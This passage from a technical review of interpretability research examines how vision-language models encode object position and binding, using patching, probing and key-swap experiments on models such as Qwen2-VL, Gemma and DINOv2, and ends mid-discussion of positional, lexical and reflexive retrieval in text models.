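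*Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a vision transformer that receives a question along with the image and found that its visual layers also developed three stages. The first stage, in the middle layers, separates images that contain the object in question from those that do not, and the second locates the object. These results make it plausible that transformers often learn to separate labels from content, but they don't settle how much the position encoding influences the form of the labels. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical vision-language models with different position encodings and checking whether the same three kinds of head appear, and in which layers.

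## What a position identifier encodes

The edits to the animal images worked as if one label meant "left" and another meant "right". But an object can be on the left in several senses. It may be near the left edge of the picture, to the left of the other objects, or first in a list that runs from left to right. A position identifier could encode at least four things:

- the object's coordinates in the image
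- its relative place, meaning where it is among the other objects
- its rank in a sequence, such as reading order (left to right, then top to bottom) or order of mention
- its rotary number, the position number that the model's designers assign to each token

In most images these properties go together, so researchers have to change the scene to separate them. Suppose an image shows four objects in a two-by-two block, and the question is about the lower-right one. The table shows what each property of that object would be after each of three changes.

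| Change | Coordinates | Relative place | Rank in reading order | Rotary number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the whole block to the left | Different | Lower right | Fourth | Different |
| Remove the upper-right object | Same | Lower right | Third | Same |
| Renumber the tokens but leave the image alone | Same | Lower right | Fourth | Different |

### One object with different neighbours

Assouel and colleagues used the first kind of change. They placed two-by-two blocks of objects in the four corners of a three-by-three grid. All four blocks include the central cell, so an object there keeps the same coordinates while its place within the block changes. It is the lower-right member of the upper-left block and the upper-left member of the lower-right block.

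In the scene description task, the models named the one object that the prompt left out. Assouel and colleagues compared the activations at the last token with two tables of predicted similarities, a coordinate table based on places in the full grid and a relative table based on places within the block. For two trials in which the missing object is in the centre of the grid but the blocks are in opposite corners, the coordinate table predicts a similarity of 1 and the relative table predicts 0.

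The Qwen models and Idefics2-8B clearly favoured relative place, while the LLaVA models showed a weaker preference. A weak preference is hard to interpret because the two tables are not independent. If every combination of block and target is equally common, the tables correlate at about 0.37, so even a purely relative code would show some agreement with coordinates.

The patching version of the test used two images with blocks in different corners. The prompt for the first image named three of the four objects, leaving out the one in the centre of the grid, which was at the lower right of its block. Assouel and colleagues saved the last-token outputs of the selection heads (the heads that choose which object to describe next) and inserted them into a run on the second image. The prompt for that image named only two objects, leaving one in the centre of the grid and one at the lower right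 of the new block. The model should name the central object if the label encodes coordinates, and the lower-right one if it encodes relative place.

The patching results followed the same pattern as the similarity analysis. The Qwen results are more convincing than they may first appear, because Qwen2-VL tends to list objects in reading order, and the central object comes before the lower-right one in every block except the original. A patch with no effect would therefore usually lead to the central object, which is the answer that coordinates predict. The relative answer requires the patch to override this tendency. For the same reason, if a LLaVA model also lists objects in reading order, it may seem to use coordinates when the patch had no effect.

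Assouel and colleagues suggest that the difference between the model families may come from their position encodings or from the smaller amount of data used to train LLaVA. There is some indirect support for the first explanation. The vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, a model family from Google, both have a learned vector for each absolute position. When Cui and colleagues ran their shifted-layout test on Gemma's encoder, the probes scored at most 10% on the other layout, far below the scores for Qwen2-VL, whose encoder uses rotary encoding. This suggests that coordinates dominate more in encoders with learned absolute positions. But Gemma is a different model from LLaVA, and a probe on the encoder does not show which information the selection heads use.

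### Why the label is not the rotary number

The key-swap experiment tests the rotary explanation. Assouel and colleagues edited the keys before the rotary rotation, so the score between a query and a key became

*q*ᵢ · R(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ)(*k*ⱼ + *D*)

where *p* is the rotary number, R the rotation and *D* the difference between the average keys at two places. The edit changes *k* but leaves *p* alone. If the heads found the red square by its rotary number, the query would still match the square's tokens after the edit, and the model would still answer "red". Instead it usually gave the other object's colour, so the heads must match something in the key itself.

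The position test on LLaVA-OneVision, described earlier, did the opposite by changing the rotary numbers but not the vectors, and the model still preferred the right letter. The two results are consistent, although they come from different tasks.

Neither experiment rules out that rotary encoding helps produce the label. Rotary numbers affect which tokens attend to each other in every layer of the backbone, so earlier layers could use them to compute a label and write it into the residual stream. The edits show only that the later heads don't find the object by its rotary number.

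### Both kinds of position in the encoder

Cui and colleagues designed a patching experiment in which the model's wrong answer depends on whether position identifiers encode coordinates or rank. For example, an image might have five places in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The clean image shows a red square at place 3, a green one at 4 and a blue one at 5, and the question asks for the colour of the rightmost square. The counterfactual image reverses the order of the colours and shifts the squares left, with blue at 1, green at 2 and red at 3.

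They replaced the image tokens for the blue and red squares, along with a strip of background around each, with the tokens for the same colours from the counterfactual image. The green square kept its original tokens. After the swap, the three squares have these labels:

| Square | Coordinate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | First |
| Red | 3 | Third |
| Green | 4 | Second |

A model that relies on coordinates should now answer "green", because 4 is the highest coordinate, while one that relies on rank should answer "red". When Cui and colleagues patched the output of the vision encoder, the model gave both answers substantial probability. The encoder therefore seems to supply both kinds of information, as their probes had suggested. The published probabilities are averages over many pairs of images, so they do not show whether the model split its probability between the two answers on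 each pair or favored one answer on some pairs and the other on the rest.

They also tested the signal that the language-model backbone produces by itself, by removing the position information from the encoder's output before making the swap. The model then almost always gave the relative answer. The pattern was similar in Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B, except that swapping the encoder's output had little effect on Gemma when the squares were in a column.

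This may explain why the Qwen models' encoding of position looked so relative in the three-by-three grid. Assouel and colleagues measured activations at the last token, late in the backbone, by which point the model may have computed relative position or kept only that part of the encoder's signal. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, however, "relative" means rank in a row of three, where the third square is always on the right.

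### Place or rank

The grid experiment has the same ambiguity, because the lower-right object in a two-by-two block is always fourth in reading order. The similarity analysis could in principle separate relative place from reading order, because the upper-right and lower-left objects are at opposite corners of the block but adjacent in reading order (second and third). However, Assouel and colleagues did not include a table based on reading order, and for a two-by-two block it would correlate at about 0.77 with the table of relative places.

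The scene description task rules out order of mention as the whole explanation, because the missing object is always described last. If the label at the last token recorded only order of mention, it would be the same in every trial, but the activations grouped by the object's place. The label could still record the object's rank in reading order, since that rank depends on the image.

The test on COCO photographs is even more ambiguous. Assouel and colleagues ordered the labels by the model's own list, so their label for the first object is an average over many photographs, recorded just before the model began its list. Inserting that label later in a list should make the model repeat the first object.

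The first object in the list might be a person in the centre of one photograph and a car on the left of another. If the labels encode location in the image, averaging them over such photographs should produce a label that doesn't identify any particular object, unless the model tends to start its lists in the same part of the image. If they encode rank in the list, the averaged label should work wherever the objects are. A successful intervention with averaged labels is therefore at least as good evidence for rank as for location.

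In a more informative version, researchers could estimate the label from photographs in which the first object is on the left, then use it on photographs in which the first object is on the right. The model would still repeat the first object if the label encodes rank, but would name whatever is on the left if the label encodes place.

Some evidence suggests that position identifiers encode a rank that is not tied to a direction in the image. Cui and colleagues found that directions learned from left-right arrangements also corrected some errors about above and below, and they suggest that the two kinds of arrangement share a component for "first" and "second". A direct test would save the last-token vector from a question about the third square in a row and insert it into a run on a column of three squares. If the vector encodes a rank, the model would choose the bottom square, whereas a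 label for "right" would have no obvious match in the column.

### The same labels in a different task

A general-purpose label for an object's position should also work when the model finds the object in a different way. The transfer from scene description to spatial questions, mentioned earlier as a control, is relevant here because spatial questions require the model to work out the target from a spatial relation. Accuracy improved in five of the seven models, and the other two, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, already answered nearly every question correctly.

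The transfer makes it unlikely that the label means "the object not yet mentioned" or "above the reference object", since neither description applies in both tasks. The label more likely identifies the target itself, by its place or its rank. The experiment does not distinguish coordinates from relative place, because a grid layout like the one in scene description would give the target the same coordinates and the same relative place in both tasks.

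This edit added a whole average, whereas most of the other interventions added the difference between two labels, which cancels whatever the two conditions have in common. The average would include anything typical of the moment before the model describes an object, and some of the improvement could come from that shared part. Adding the label for a wrong place would be a useful control. If the label identifies an object, the model should then give the colour of the object at that place.

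### Location codes on the words

The labels discussed so far are on image tokens or at the end of the prompt, but Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied the words that name the objects. They propose that when a model reads "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the activation on "dog" comes to include a "spatial ID", a vector that records where the dog is. This vector resembles what the ID retrieval heads are supposed to write at the words for an object.

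To find where models carry location information, Kang and colleagues asked them the same question about a photograph and its mirror image, then replaced some of the photograph's activations with those from the mirror image, one layer at a time. Replacing the activations of the image tokens strongly affected the answer in early layers, and the effect faded in later ones. Replacing those of all the text tokens had little effect in early layers and a strong effect in later ones. Replacing those of only the object words had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that the location passes through these words on its way to the answer.

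A control experiment recoloured the image instead of mirroring it, and the results were mostly noise. This control is less informative than it seems, because the score divides the effect of the swap by the effect of changing the whole image, and recolouring hardly changes an answer about left and right. The denominator is therefore close to zero, and the scores ranged from about −20 to 20.

They then extracted the codes from 86,400 synthetic images. Each showed two objects in a four-by-four grid on a natural background. For each object, they subtracted its average activation over all 16 places from its activation at one place, then averaged the result over objects:

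Δ(*i*, *j*) = mean over objects of [*φ*(object at *i*, *j*) − average *φ*(object)]

Here *φ* is the activation on the word for the object. Kang and colleagues plotted the 16 vectors along a horizontal and a vertical direction, and in the middle layers of many of the 11 models, the vectors formed an approximate four-by-four grid. The activation for "left" was closer to the codes for the left side of the grid.

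A purely relative code could also produce this grid, even though it looks like a map of coordinates. The second object could be in any of the other 15 cells. When the first object is in the leftmost column, 12 of those cells are to its right and none are to its left. For the next three columns, the numbers of cells to the right and left are 8 and 4, 4 and 8, and 0 and 12. Suppose the activation encoded only which side the second object was on, as +1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for the same column. Averaged over the second object's positions, it would be 0.8, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.8 for the four columns, which are evenly spaced. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the codes with the second object always on the same side.

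Kang and colleagues attribute the codes to the model's position encoding. In their simplified derivation, attention copies the vector of the dog's image token to the word "dog". That vector is the sum of a content part and a position part, and subtracting the average over places removes the content. In three models, a linear map from the position encodings, restricted to three dimensions, explained 85% to 90% of the variation in the spatial IDs. This fit doesn't rule out a relative code either, because the averages of a relative code also change smoothly with the coordinates.

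### Changing the codes

To test whether the models use these codes, Kang and colleagues edited the codes on the object words while the models answered questions about COCO photographs. They added the code for one place and subtracted the code for its mirror image, choosing the places most likely to reverse the answer. The edits reversed the model's preference between the right and wrong answers in about 64% of cases (the median across the 11 models), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

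The high rate for random vectors suggests that the edits were disruptive. Kang and colleagues scaled each code to five times the length of the activation they were editing. They argue that subtracting the opposite code brings the length back down, but codes for places on opposite sides should point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other would make the edit longer. The difference from random vectors still shows that the direction of the edit matters, but the edited activations were probably far outside their normal range.

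The location information is concentrated on the object words but not confined to them. In tests on four Qwen and LLaVA models, applying the codes to the object words had an effect of 46% to 81%, compared with 15% to 48% when they were applied to the words "left" and "right" in the question.

Most of these experiments concern where an object is, which is different from binding. Moving the code on "dog" makes the model say that the dog is on the other side, but not that it has another object's colour. In one appendix experiment that does involve binding, Kang and colleagues used pairs of images in which two objects kept their places but exchanged colours. Swapping the middle-layer activations on the colour words between the two runs changed the answer, while swapping those on the object word had no effect in the example they describe in detail. The pattern held on average over 100 images.

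They conclude that the colour word carries the location of that colour, and that the model matches it to the location carried by the object word, as a position identifier should allow. But the colour word might instead carry information about the object that has the colour, such as its shape or name, and swapping the whole activation would move that information too. Adding only a location code to the colour word would distinguish between these possibilities.

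The codes also seem to describe the flat picture better than the three-dimensional scene. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing an object's vertical code changed answers about whether it was in front of or behind something, though the paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "front" or "behind". Changing only the horizontal code did not affect LLaVA's answers about above and below. In some other models, the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated, so those models may partly confuse them.

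### Order in time

Kang and colleagues repeated the approach with video models. Using synthetic eight-frame videos, they extracted a code for the frame in which an object appeared, again from the word for the object. The activation for "before" was closer to the codes for early frames, and the one for "after" to those for late frames. On natural videos, adding the code for a later frame made LLaVA-Video favour "after", and adding one for an earlier frame made it favour "before". In a small test with three locations and eight frames, the directions for time and place were well separated.

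These temporal codes don't seem to require explicit time numbers in the rotary encoding. Kang and colleagues found them in Qwen2.5-VL, which has such numbers, and also in LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, which receive the video's length and number of frames as text. They note that this finding goes beyond their simple derivation from position encodings.

The codes for the last one or two frames were often much further from the others than the frames' spacing would predict. Kang and colleagues suggest that training data may be the cause, because many questions about videos depend mainly on how the video ends. If so, the codes reflect what the model has learned to use as well as when something happened. Because every synthetic video had the same length, it is also unclear whether the codes record a frame's number or its order relative to other events. Researchers could test this by showing the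 same two events early in a long video and late in a short one.

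## Where the position signal comes from

When Qwen2-VL-7B answers a question about three squares, the vector at its last position holds the rank of the square being asked about a few layers before it holds the colour. The model can use this rank only if the image tokens carry matching information. Cui and colleagues asked which part of the model puts that information there. The vision encoder might compute it, the backbone might work it out from the image tokens, or both might contribute. If it comes from the encoder, the model would confuse objects whenever the encoder represented the layout badly, even if the backbone used its labels perfectly.

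They studied five open-weight models: Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Besides coloured squares, they used coloured shapes, pictures of things such as an apple or a key, and 1,074 composite photographs. Each composite combined two pictures from What'sUp, a test of spatial understanding, so that a central object such as a chair had a different object on either side.

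### Strips in the background

The probes on the projector's output, described earlier, learned to identify the left, middle and right objects from the tokens that the objects cover. When Cui and colleagues applied these probes to the rest of the image's tokens, they also gave definite predictions for empty background. The probes labelled the tokens above and below the left-hand square "left" and those above and below the middle square "middle", which divided the image into vertical strips. When the objects stood in a column, the strips were horizontal. The pattern also appeared in the What'sUp photographs and when the researchers placed their objects on 15 realistic backgrounds.

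Cui and colleagues conclude that the background tokens contain information about the order of nearby objects. A simpler explanation is that each background token encodes its own row and column. The objects were always in the same places in the synthetic images, so a probe that read columns would do as well as one that read order.

Evidence from Gemma's encoder favours the simpler explanation, at least for the first layer. This encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the input. A probe at layer 0, before any attention, identified the squares with 100% accuracy. On background tokens in a square's column, it gave that square's label an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.20 on tokens elsewhere. Patches haven't exchanged any information at that point, so a background token can't contain information about a square, and the probe must be using the token's own coordinates.

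Qwen2-VL's encoder has no such position vector and supplies position only inside attention, through its rotary encoding. The probe's accuracy was at chance (29%) at layer 0, but rose to 91% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10. The strips formed over the same layers. Cui and colleagues suggest that patches in the same row or column as an object attend to it in similar ways, which spreads position information along rows and columns over successive layers.

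They also placed three squares on a diagonal, and the probes divided the background into diagonal bands. A linear probe that read only coordinates would do this too. If the squares run from top left to bottom right, the sum of the row and column numbers is enough to tell them apart, and this sum is constant along each band.

The test with shifted layouts showed that the encoder represents rank as well as coordinates in later layers. But it covered only the tokens on the squares, so it doesn't show whether the background also contains rank. Cui and colleagues had to change the background to find out whether the model uses it.

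### Swapping squares and swapping strips

Suppose the clean image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question is about the square to the left of the green one. The counterfactual image shows the same squares in reverse order. Cui and colleagues replaced the red square's tokens in the clean image with those of the red square in the counterfactual image, and did the same for the blue square. Each place kept its colour, but the vectors for red now came from a square in third position and the vectors for blue from one in first position. A model that relies on the position information in these vectors should answer "blue".

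They made the swap in two sizes. The smaller one covered only the tokens of the two squares, four per square in Qwen2-VL-7B. The larger one also included the strip of background around each square, four tokens wide in an image of 12 by 12 tokens. They patched one stage at a time, first the vectors leaving the projector and then the residual stream at each layer of the backbone, using 100 image pairs per condition.

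In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the strips changed the answer to blue at the projector's output and at every layer up to about 24. Swapping only the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. The pattern was similar with shapes, pictures of objects, composite photographs and realistic backgrounds. With squares on a diagonal, swapping the strips changed the answer up to about layer 20, and swapping only the squares had a weak effect.

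The strip swap stops working at about the layer where the colour has reached the last position in the last-token experiment. After that, changes to the image tokens come too late. The swap already works at the projector's output, before the backbone has processed anything, so the order that the strips carry must come from the encoder. The order can't come from the rotary numbers, because the swap moves the vectors and leaves the numbers of each place unchanged.

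Three of the five models differ from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips changed the answer only from layer 1 onwards, not at the projector's output. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the model's DeepStack design, which adds vectors from intermediate encoder layers to the image tokens in the first layers of the backbone. A swap at the projector's output leaves these vectors in their original places, so they can presumably restore the original order. The encoder would then still be the source of the position signal, but the signal would reach the backbone by two routes.

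In Gemma, swapping the encoder's output had little effect when the squares stood in a column. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder's output lacks vertical order. However, they report that probes on Gemma's encoder layers gave the same results for columns as for rows, so the encoder's output may contain vertical order that the backbone doesn't depend on. If Gemma's backbone numbers image tokens row by row, the tokens of a higher square come before those of a lower one, and the backbone could get vertical order from the sequence alone.

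Pixtral is the clearest exception. Swapping the strips had no effect at the projector's output or in the first seven layers of the backbone. Swaps changed the answer only at layers 8 to 17, and the effect was weak for most vertical arrangements. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's backbone seems to construct the order itself, with little help from the encoder. They suggest this may explain its low accuracy on the synthetic images.

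The two kinds of swap also replace very different amounts of the image. If the strips run the full height, two of them contain 96 of Qwen2-VL's 144 image tokens, whereas the two squares contain 8. This could explain part of the difference in effect. The Gemma test is somewhat reassuring for objects in a row, because its strips were only as wide as its squares and would cover 96 of 256 tokens.

Cui and colleagues do not report swapping the background without the squares. If that swap changed the answer, the background would be enough to determine the order. If it did not, the model would probably be combining evidence from the squares and their surroundings, and the squares-only swap would fail because it makes the two conflict.

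### Removing the layout

To find out what the backbone can do without help from the encoder, Cui and colleagues removed the layout from the image tokens before the backbone received them. They made two replacements:

1. They replaced the tokens of each square with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of another image.
2. They replaced all the background tokens with those from an empty image.

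The colours were still in the right places in the sequence, but the vectors no longer recorded which square was on the left. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the replacement for the four models where Cui and colleagues report it.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
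| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

Accuracy fell sharply in the Qwen2-VL models and Gemma, which shows that they normally depend on what the encoder provides. Cui and colleagues compare the remaining accuracy with a chance level of 33.3%, for a choice among three objects, and conclude that the backbone can partly compensate. This comparison is generous because the question always names the middle object, so a model that merely avoided repeating it would be right half the time by choosing between the other two. The scores of 57% to 62% on squares are only slightly above 50%, and some of the other scores are no better than 50%.

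Some of the scores also suggest that the replacement changes more than the layout. Qwen2-VL-2B was right on only 19% of the object pictures, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have named the object on the wrong side or given another wrong answer, such as the object in the question. Pixtral's accuracy on shapes rose from 55% to 78%. The original tokens may have been misleading it, or the replacements may have made the shapes easier to recognise.

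The replacement doesn't remove all position information either. A square that stood alone in the middle still has tokens that encode that position, so the backbone receives three squares that all appear to be in the same place. The empty image's background tokens probably still contain their own coordinates, at least in Gemma, whose encoder adds them at the input. The backbone therefore receives contradictory position information, and it might do better with none.

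Repeating the squares-only swap under these conditions gives the stronger evidence for a second source. In the first layers, this swap can't change anything, because the replacement gives a red square the same tokens wherever it stands. It can have an effect only after the backbone has added order information to the squares' tokens. This time, swapping the squares alone changed the answer, in Qwen2-VL-7B for swaps within layers 11 to 20 and in Qwen3-VL-8B for swaps at layers 12 to 23.

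This suggests that the backbone can build its own order labels and store them on the object tokens, possibly by using the rotary numbers, which the replacement doesn't change. However, the filter for correct answers removed many trials. In the diagonal version of the experiment, it left 18 to 46 of the 100 pairs, and some conditions in the smaller Qwen2-VL and in Qwen3-VL had no valid pairs.

Cui and colleagues infer that the position signal has a main source in the vision encoder and a secondary one in the backbone, which strengthens the order information or replaces it when it is missing. This fits the Qwen models and Gemma's rows reasonably well. In Pixtral, the backbone seems to be the main source, since the strip swap on normal images and the squares-only swap after the replacement work at the same layers, 8 to 17. But the squares-only swap did not change Pixtral's answers on normal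 images. So even when the backbone builds the order information, that information may not be only on the object tokens, and the empty background in the replaced images may confine it to them.

### On the objects or across the image

Assouel and colleagues found that swapping keys changed the colour that models reported, and concluded that position identifiers are stored locally, in the keys of the image tokens that cover each object. But when Cui and colleagues swapped the tokens of the same kind of object in one of the same models, the answer usually stayed the same.

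The key swap shows that changing the object tokens can be enough to redirect the answer. It doesn't show that the background has no position information, because Assouel and colleagues did not edit the background. The two studies would therefore be compatible if the model used both sources, except that the object tokens were enough in one study and not in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could matter:

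| | Key swap (Assouel and colleagues) | Squares-only swap (Cui and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The colour of a named shape | The colour of the square beside another square |
| Layout in Qwen2-VL-7B | Four objects in a two-by-two grid | Three squares in a row, column or diagonal |
| What the edit changes | Keys only | The whole residual stream |
| What goes in | An average difference between two places | Activations from a real second image |
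| Strength | 1 in June 2025, 2 in December 2025 | Not applicable |
| Layers | Several late layers at once | One layer at a time |
| Result in Qwen2-VL-7B | 93% to 99% redirected in June | No reliable change |

The strength of the edit could matter if the model combines the label on an object with other evidence about its place. Let *s* be the advantage in attention score that the labels give to the right object, and *b* the advantage from everything that the edit leaves alone, such as the surrounding background. Adding α times the average difference to one object and subtracting it from the other changes the total advantage to

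(1 − 2α)*s* + *b*

Suppose *b* is twice as large as *s*. With a strength of 1, the total is −*s* + 2*s* = *s*, and the model still retrieves the right colour. With a strength of 2, the total is −3*s* + 2*s* = −*s*, and the model retrieves the wrong one. A doubled edit can therefore make the model retrieve the wrong colour even when a natural exchange of labels, which corresponds to a strength of 1, does not.

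This may partly explain why Assouel and colleagues reported high success for all their models at strength 2. It can't explain the whole disagreement, because in June they used a strength of 1 on Qwen2-VL-7B and still redirected nearly all the answers.

The site of the edit could matter because later layers can undo one edit more easily than the other. When Cui and colleagues replace the squares' tokens at one layer, the surrounding tokens still encode the old layout, and attention in the next layers can copy it back onto the squares. The key swap is applied again at every layer where the retrieval heads read, so later layers can't undo it. This explanation works better for early layers than for late ones. A swap at layer 21 also had no reliable effect, even though few layers remain to restore the old layout before the model reads the colour.

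What the model needs position for depends on the question. To report the colour of the square in a grid of four different shapes, the model can find the square by its shape and then use any label that tells the objects apart. A small label on each object could be enough for this. To find the square to the left of the green one, the model has to compare the objects' positions, and it may use the whole layout, including the background.

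Swapping labels should also affect the two questions differently. Suppose a researcher swaps all the position information of a red square and a blue circle early in the backbone, and asks for the colour of the square. The ID retrieval heads find the square by its shape and copy the circle's old label. The feature retrieval heads then look for that label, which is now on the square, and return "red", so the two effects cancel. The swap should change the answer only if it happens after the model has copied the label, in layers 12 to 16 of Qwen2-VL, and before it uses the label, from about layer 20.

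With "to the left of the green square", the question itself determines which place to look for, so nothing cancels and an early exchange should redirect the answer, as the strip swap did. Assouel and colleagues avoided the cancellation by editing only the keys in late layers.

A direct test would ask both questions about the same images, using one model and one method. Each image could show three objects in a row, each with its own colour and shape, and the researchers could exchange the activations of the objects alone, the background alone, or both. The exchange would have to happen at about layers 17 to 20, so that it does not cancel for the question about a named shape. The competing explanations predict different outcomes for the objects-only exchange:

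| If the model retrieves colours using | Colour of the square | Colour of the object left of the green one |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the objects | Changes | Changes |
| Position information spread across the strips | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Object labels for one question and the wider layout for the other | Changes | Stays the same |

The published results match the last row, but each column comes from a different method, so the question may not explain the difference between them. Repeating the test with keys alone, at a strength of 1, would show whether the method matters. Swapping an equally large block of background elsewhere in the image would control for the size of the strips.

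So far, the claim that identifiers are localized on object tokens is well supported only in the sense that editing those tokens can redirect retrieval when the question names a shape. Results on four image sets support the claim that position is distributed, and LLaVA-OneVision's need for padding around the objects also suggests this. But neither result shows that the background carries a label for a particular object. Each background token might instead record its own location, and the model might work out an object's place by comparing the object with its surroundings.

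### How patches come to belong together

Both accounts assume that the tokens of one object are grouped in a way the model can use. In these experiments, an object covers four image tokens in Qwen2-VL, but an object in a photograph can cover dozens. For a label to stand for the object, the model has to identify which tokens should share it.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision encoders represent whether two image patches lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. They trained probes to predict it for pairs of patches from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. Each image had 1,369 patches, and the training used a random sample of 64 per image.

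They compared several kinds of probe to find out what form the information takes. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. This can't work well for a comparison. Suppose patches on one object carry the tag +1 and patches on another carry −1. Two patches from the same object add up to +2 or −2, and two patches from different objects add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases. Multiplying the tags does, because the product is +1 for patches on the same object and −1 otherwise. A quadratic probe works in this way:

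IsSameObject(*x*, *y*) = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

Here *x* and *y* are the vectors of the two patches, *W*₁ and *W*₂ project them onto a small number of learned directions, *b* is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. The comparison has the same form as the match between a query and a key, so in principle an attention head could make it.

The quadratic probe did best from the middle layers on. It also outperformed a probe that first classified each patch by object and then compared the classes, which suggests that the encoder represents more than object type. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, since most pairs of patches lie on different objects. The last column below is the share of that baseline's errors that the probe avoided.

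| Encoder | Best accuracy | Baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| Large encoder trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

All four encoders are vision transformers, so the differences come from training. DINOv2 learns to give similar outputs for different views of the same image, and CLIP learns to match images with captions. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which apparently requires less knowledge of which patches go together. CLIP is the closest to the encoders in many vision-language models, including the SigLIP encoder in Gemma 3, which also learns from captions. The evidence for grouping is therefore weaker for these models than the headline figure of 90% suggests.

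The hardest case is two objects that look the same. Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, and applied their probe at each layer of DINOv2. Early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, so red parts of different objects went together. The middle layers grouped patches by the individual object. The later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

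In another image, they placed four copies of the same car with the patches aligned in the same way on each. Subtracting the vectors of matching patches on two cars removes most of the content, as in the experiments on binding vectors. The differences between the first car and each of the others formed three separate clusters, along just three directions. This suggests that the encoder marks individual objects by adding a small component to their features. The mark probably depends on position, because only position distinguishes identical patches on identical objects. Li and colleagues found that position also became harder to decode in the deeper layers, where the grouping by individual object weakened.

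They also tested whether the encoder uses this component. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled it among the patches of each image and retrained a small network to outline objects from the result. The average overlap with the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving every patch of an object the same average component raised the overlap to 37.0%. Attention weights in the middle layers correlated with the same-object score, but only at 0.16 to 0.20. Li and colleagues say they don't establish a causal link between this kind of binding and task performance, and their tests cover only segmentation.

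Knowing which patches belong together is different from knowing which features do. Huang and colleagues measured the second with the object code, which lists the combinations of features present in a scene. They trained probes to predict this code one object at a time, telling each probe which of the earlier objects were present. The sum of the probes' errors, measured in bits, estimates how much uncertainty about the objects remains for someone who has the encoder's output:

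binding information = uncertainty before − uncertainty remaining

A probe's error can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling noise. So if the scene has 40 bits of uncertainty and the probes leave 10, the encoder's output contains at least 30 bits of binding information, and possibly more that the probes could not extract.

The probes recovered about half of the binding information from DINOv2-Large's summary vector and over 90% from its patch vectors. Both figures are lower bounds, so the patch result is strong evidence that the patch vectors contain the information. The summary-vector result is weaker evidence that the information is missing there, although Huang and colleagues tried several families of probe, including deep networks.

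The probe that worked on the patch vectors used attention to choose among them, much as a language-model backbone does. A single patch, or a few neighbouring ones, may therefore already combine an object's colour and shape, and a head that attends to the right place would retrieve both. In that case, the encoder has bound the features within each object, and the backbone mainly has to find the right object, which is what position identifiers are supposed to do.

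The DINOv2 results also suggest that it matters which encoder layer the backbone receives. Grouping by individual object peaks about three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-Large, then gives way to grouping by type, which does not help tell two similar cars apart. Qwen3-VL passes on intermediate layers through DeepStack, so it could keep some of the information that the last layers lose. However, Li and colleagues did not test a Qwen encoder, and encoders trained on captions peak at different depths, about two-thirds of the way through for CLIP.

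## Binding by content instead of position

If an object's image tokens already combine its colour and shape, a model asked for the colour of the square may not need to know where the square is. It could find the tokens that encode a square and read the colour from them. This is content-based binding, in which the model retrieves an attribute using the identity of the object or of the attribute itself. The best evidence for it comes from text-only models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal blurs in the middle of long lists, and they identified what models use to compensate.

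### Three ways to find a bound word

Suppose a passage reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. Just before the model answers, the vector at the last position must hold something that leads to "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three possibilities:

- In positional retrieval, the vector holds the place of Ann's group in the list (first), and the model returns the item in that group.
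- In lexical retrieval, it holds the word from the question, "Ann", and the model returns the item bound to that word.
- In reflexive retrieval, it holds a pointer to the answer word itself, and the model follows the pointer back to "ale" in the passage.

The seemingly indirect reflexive route makes sense for the reverse question, "Who loves ale?" Attention only reads from earlier positions, so the model can't store information about "ale" at the word "Ann", which comes first, but it can store a pointer to "Ann" at the word "ale". When the question mentions ale, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it to "Ann".

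All three routes normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of inputs for which the answers differ. In their example, the original passage is the one above, with the question of what Tim loves. In the counterfactual passage, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They saved the last position's vector from the counterfactual run and put it into the original run:

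| What the swapped vector carries | What it leads to in the original passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the group (second) | Joe's group | Jam |
| The word "Ann" | The item bound to Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's group | Tea |

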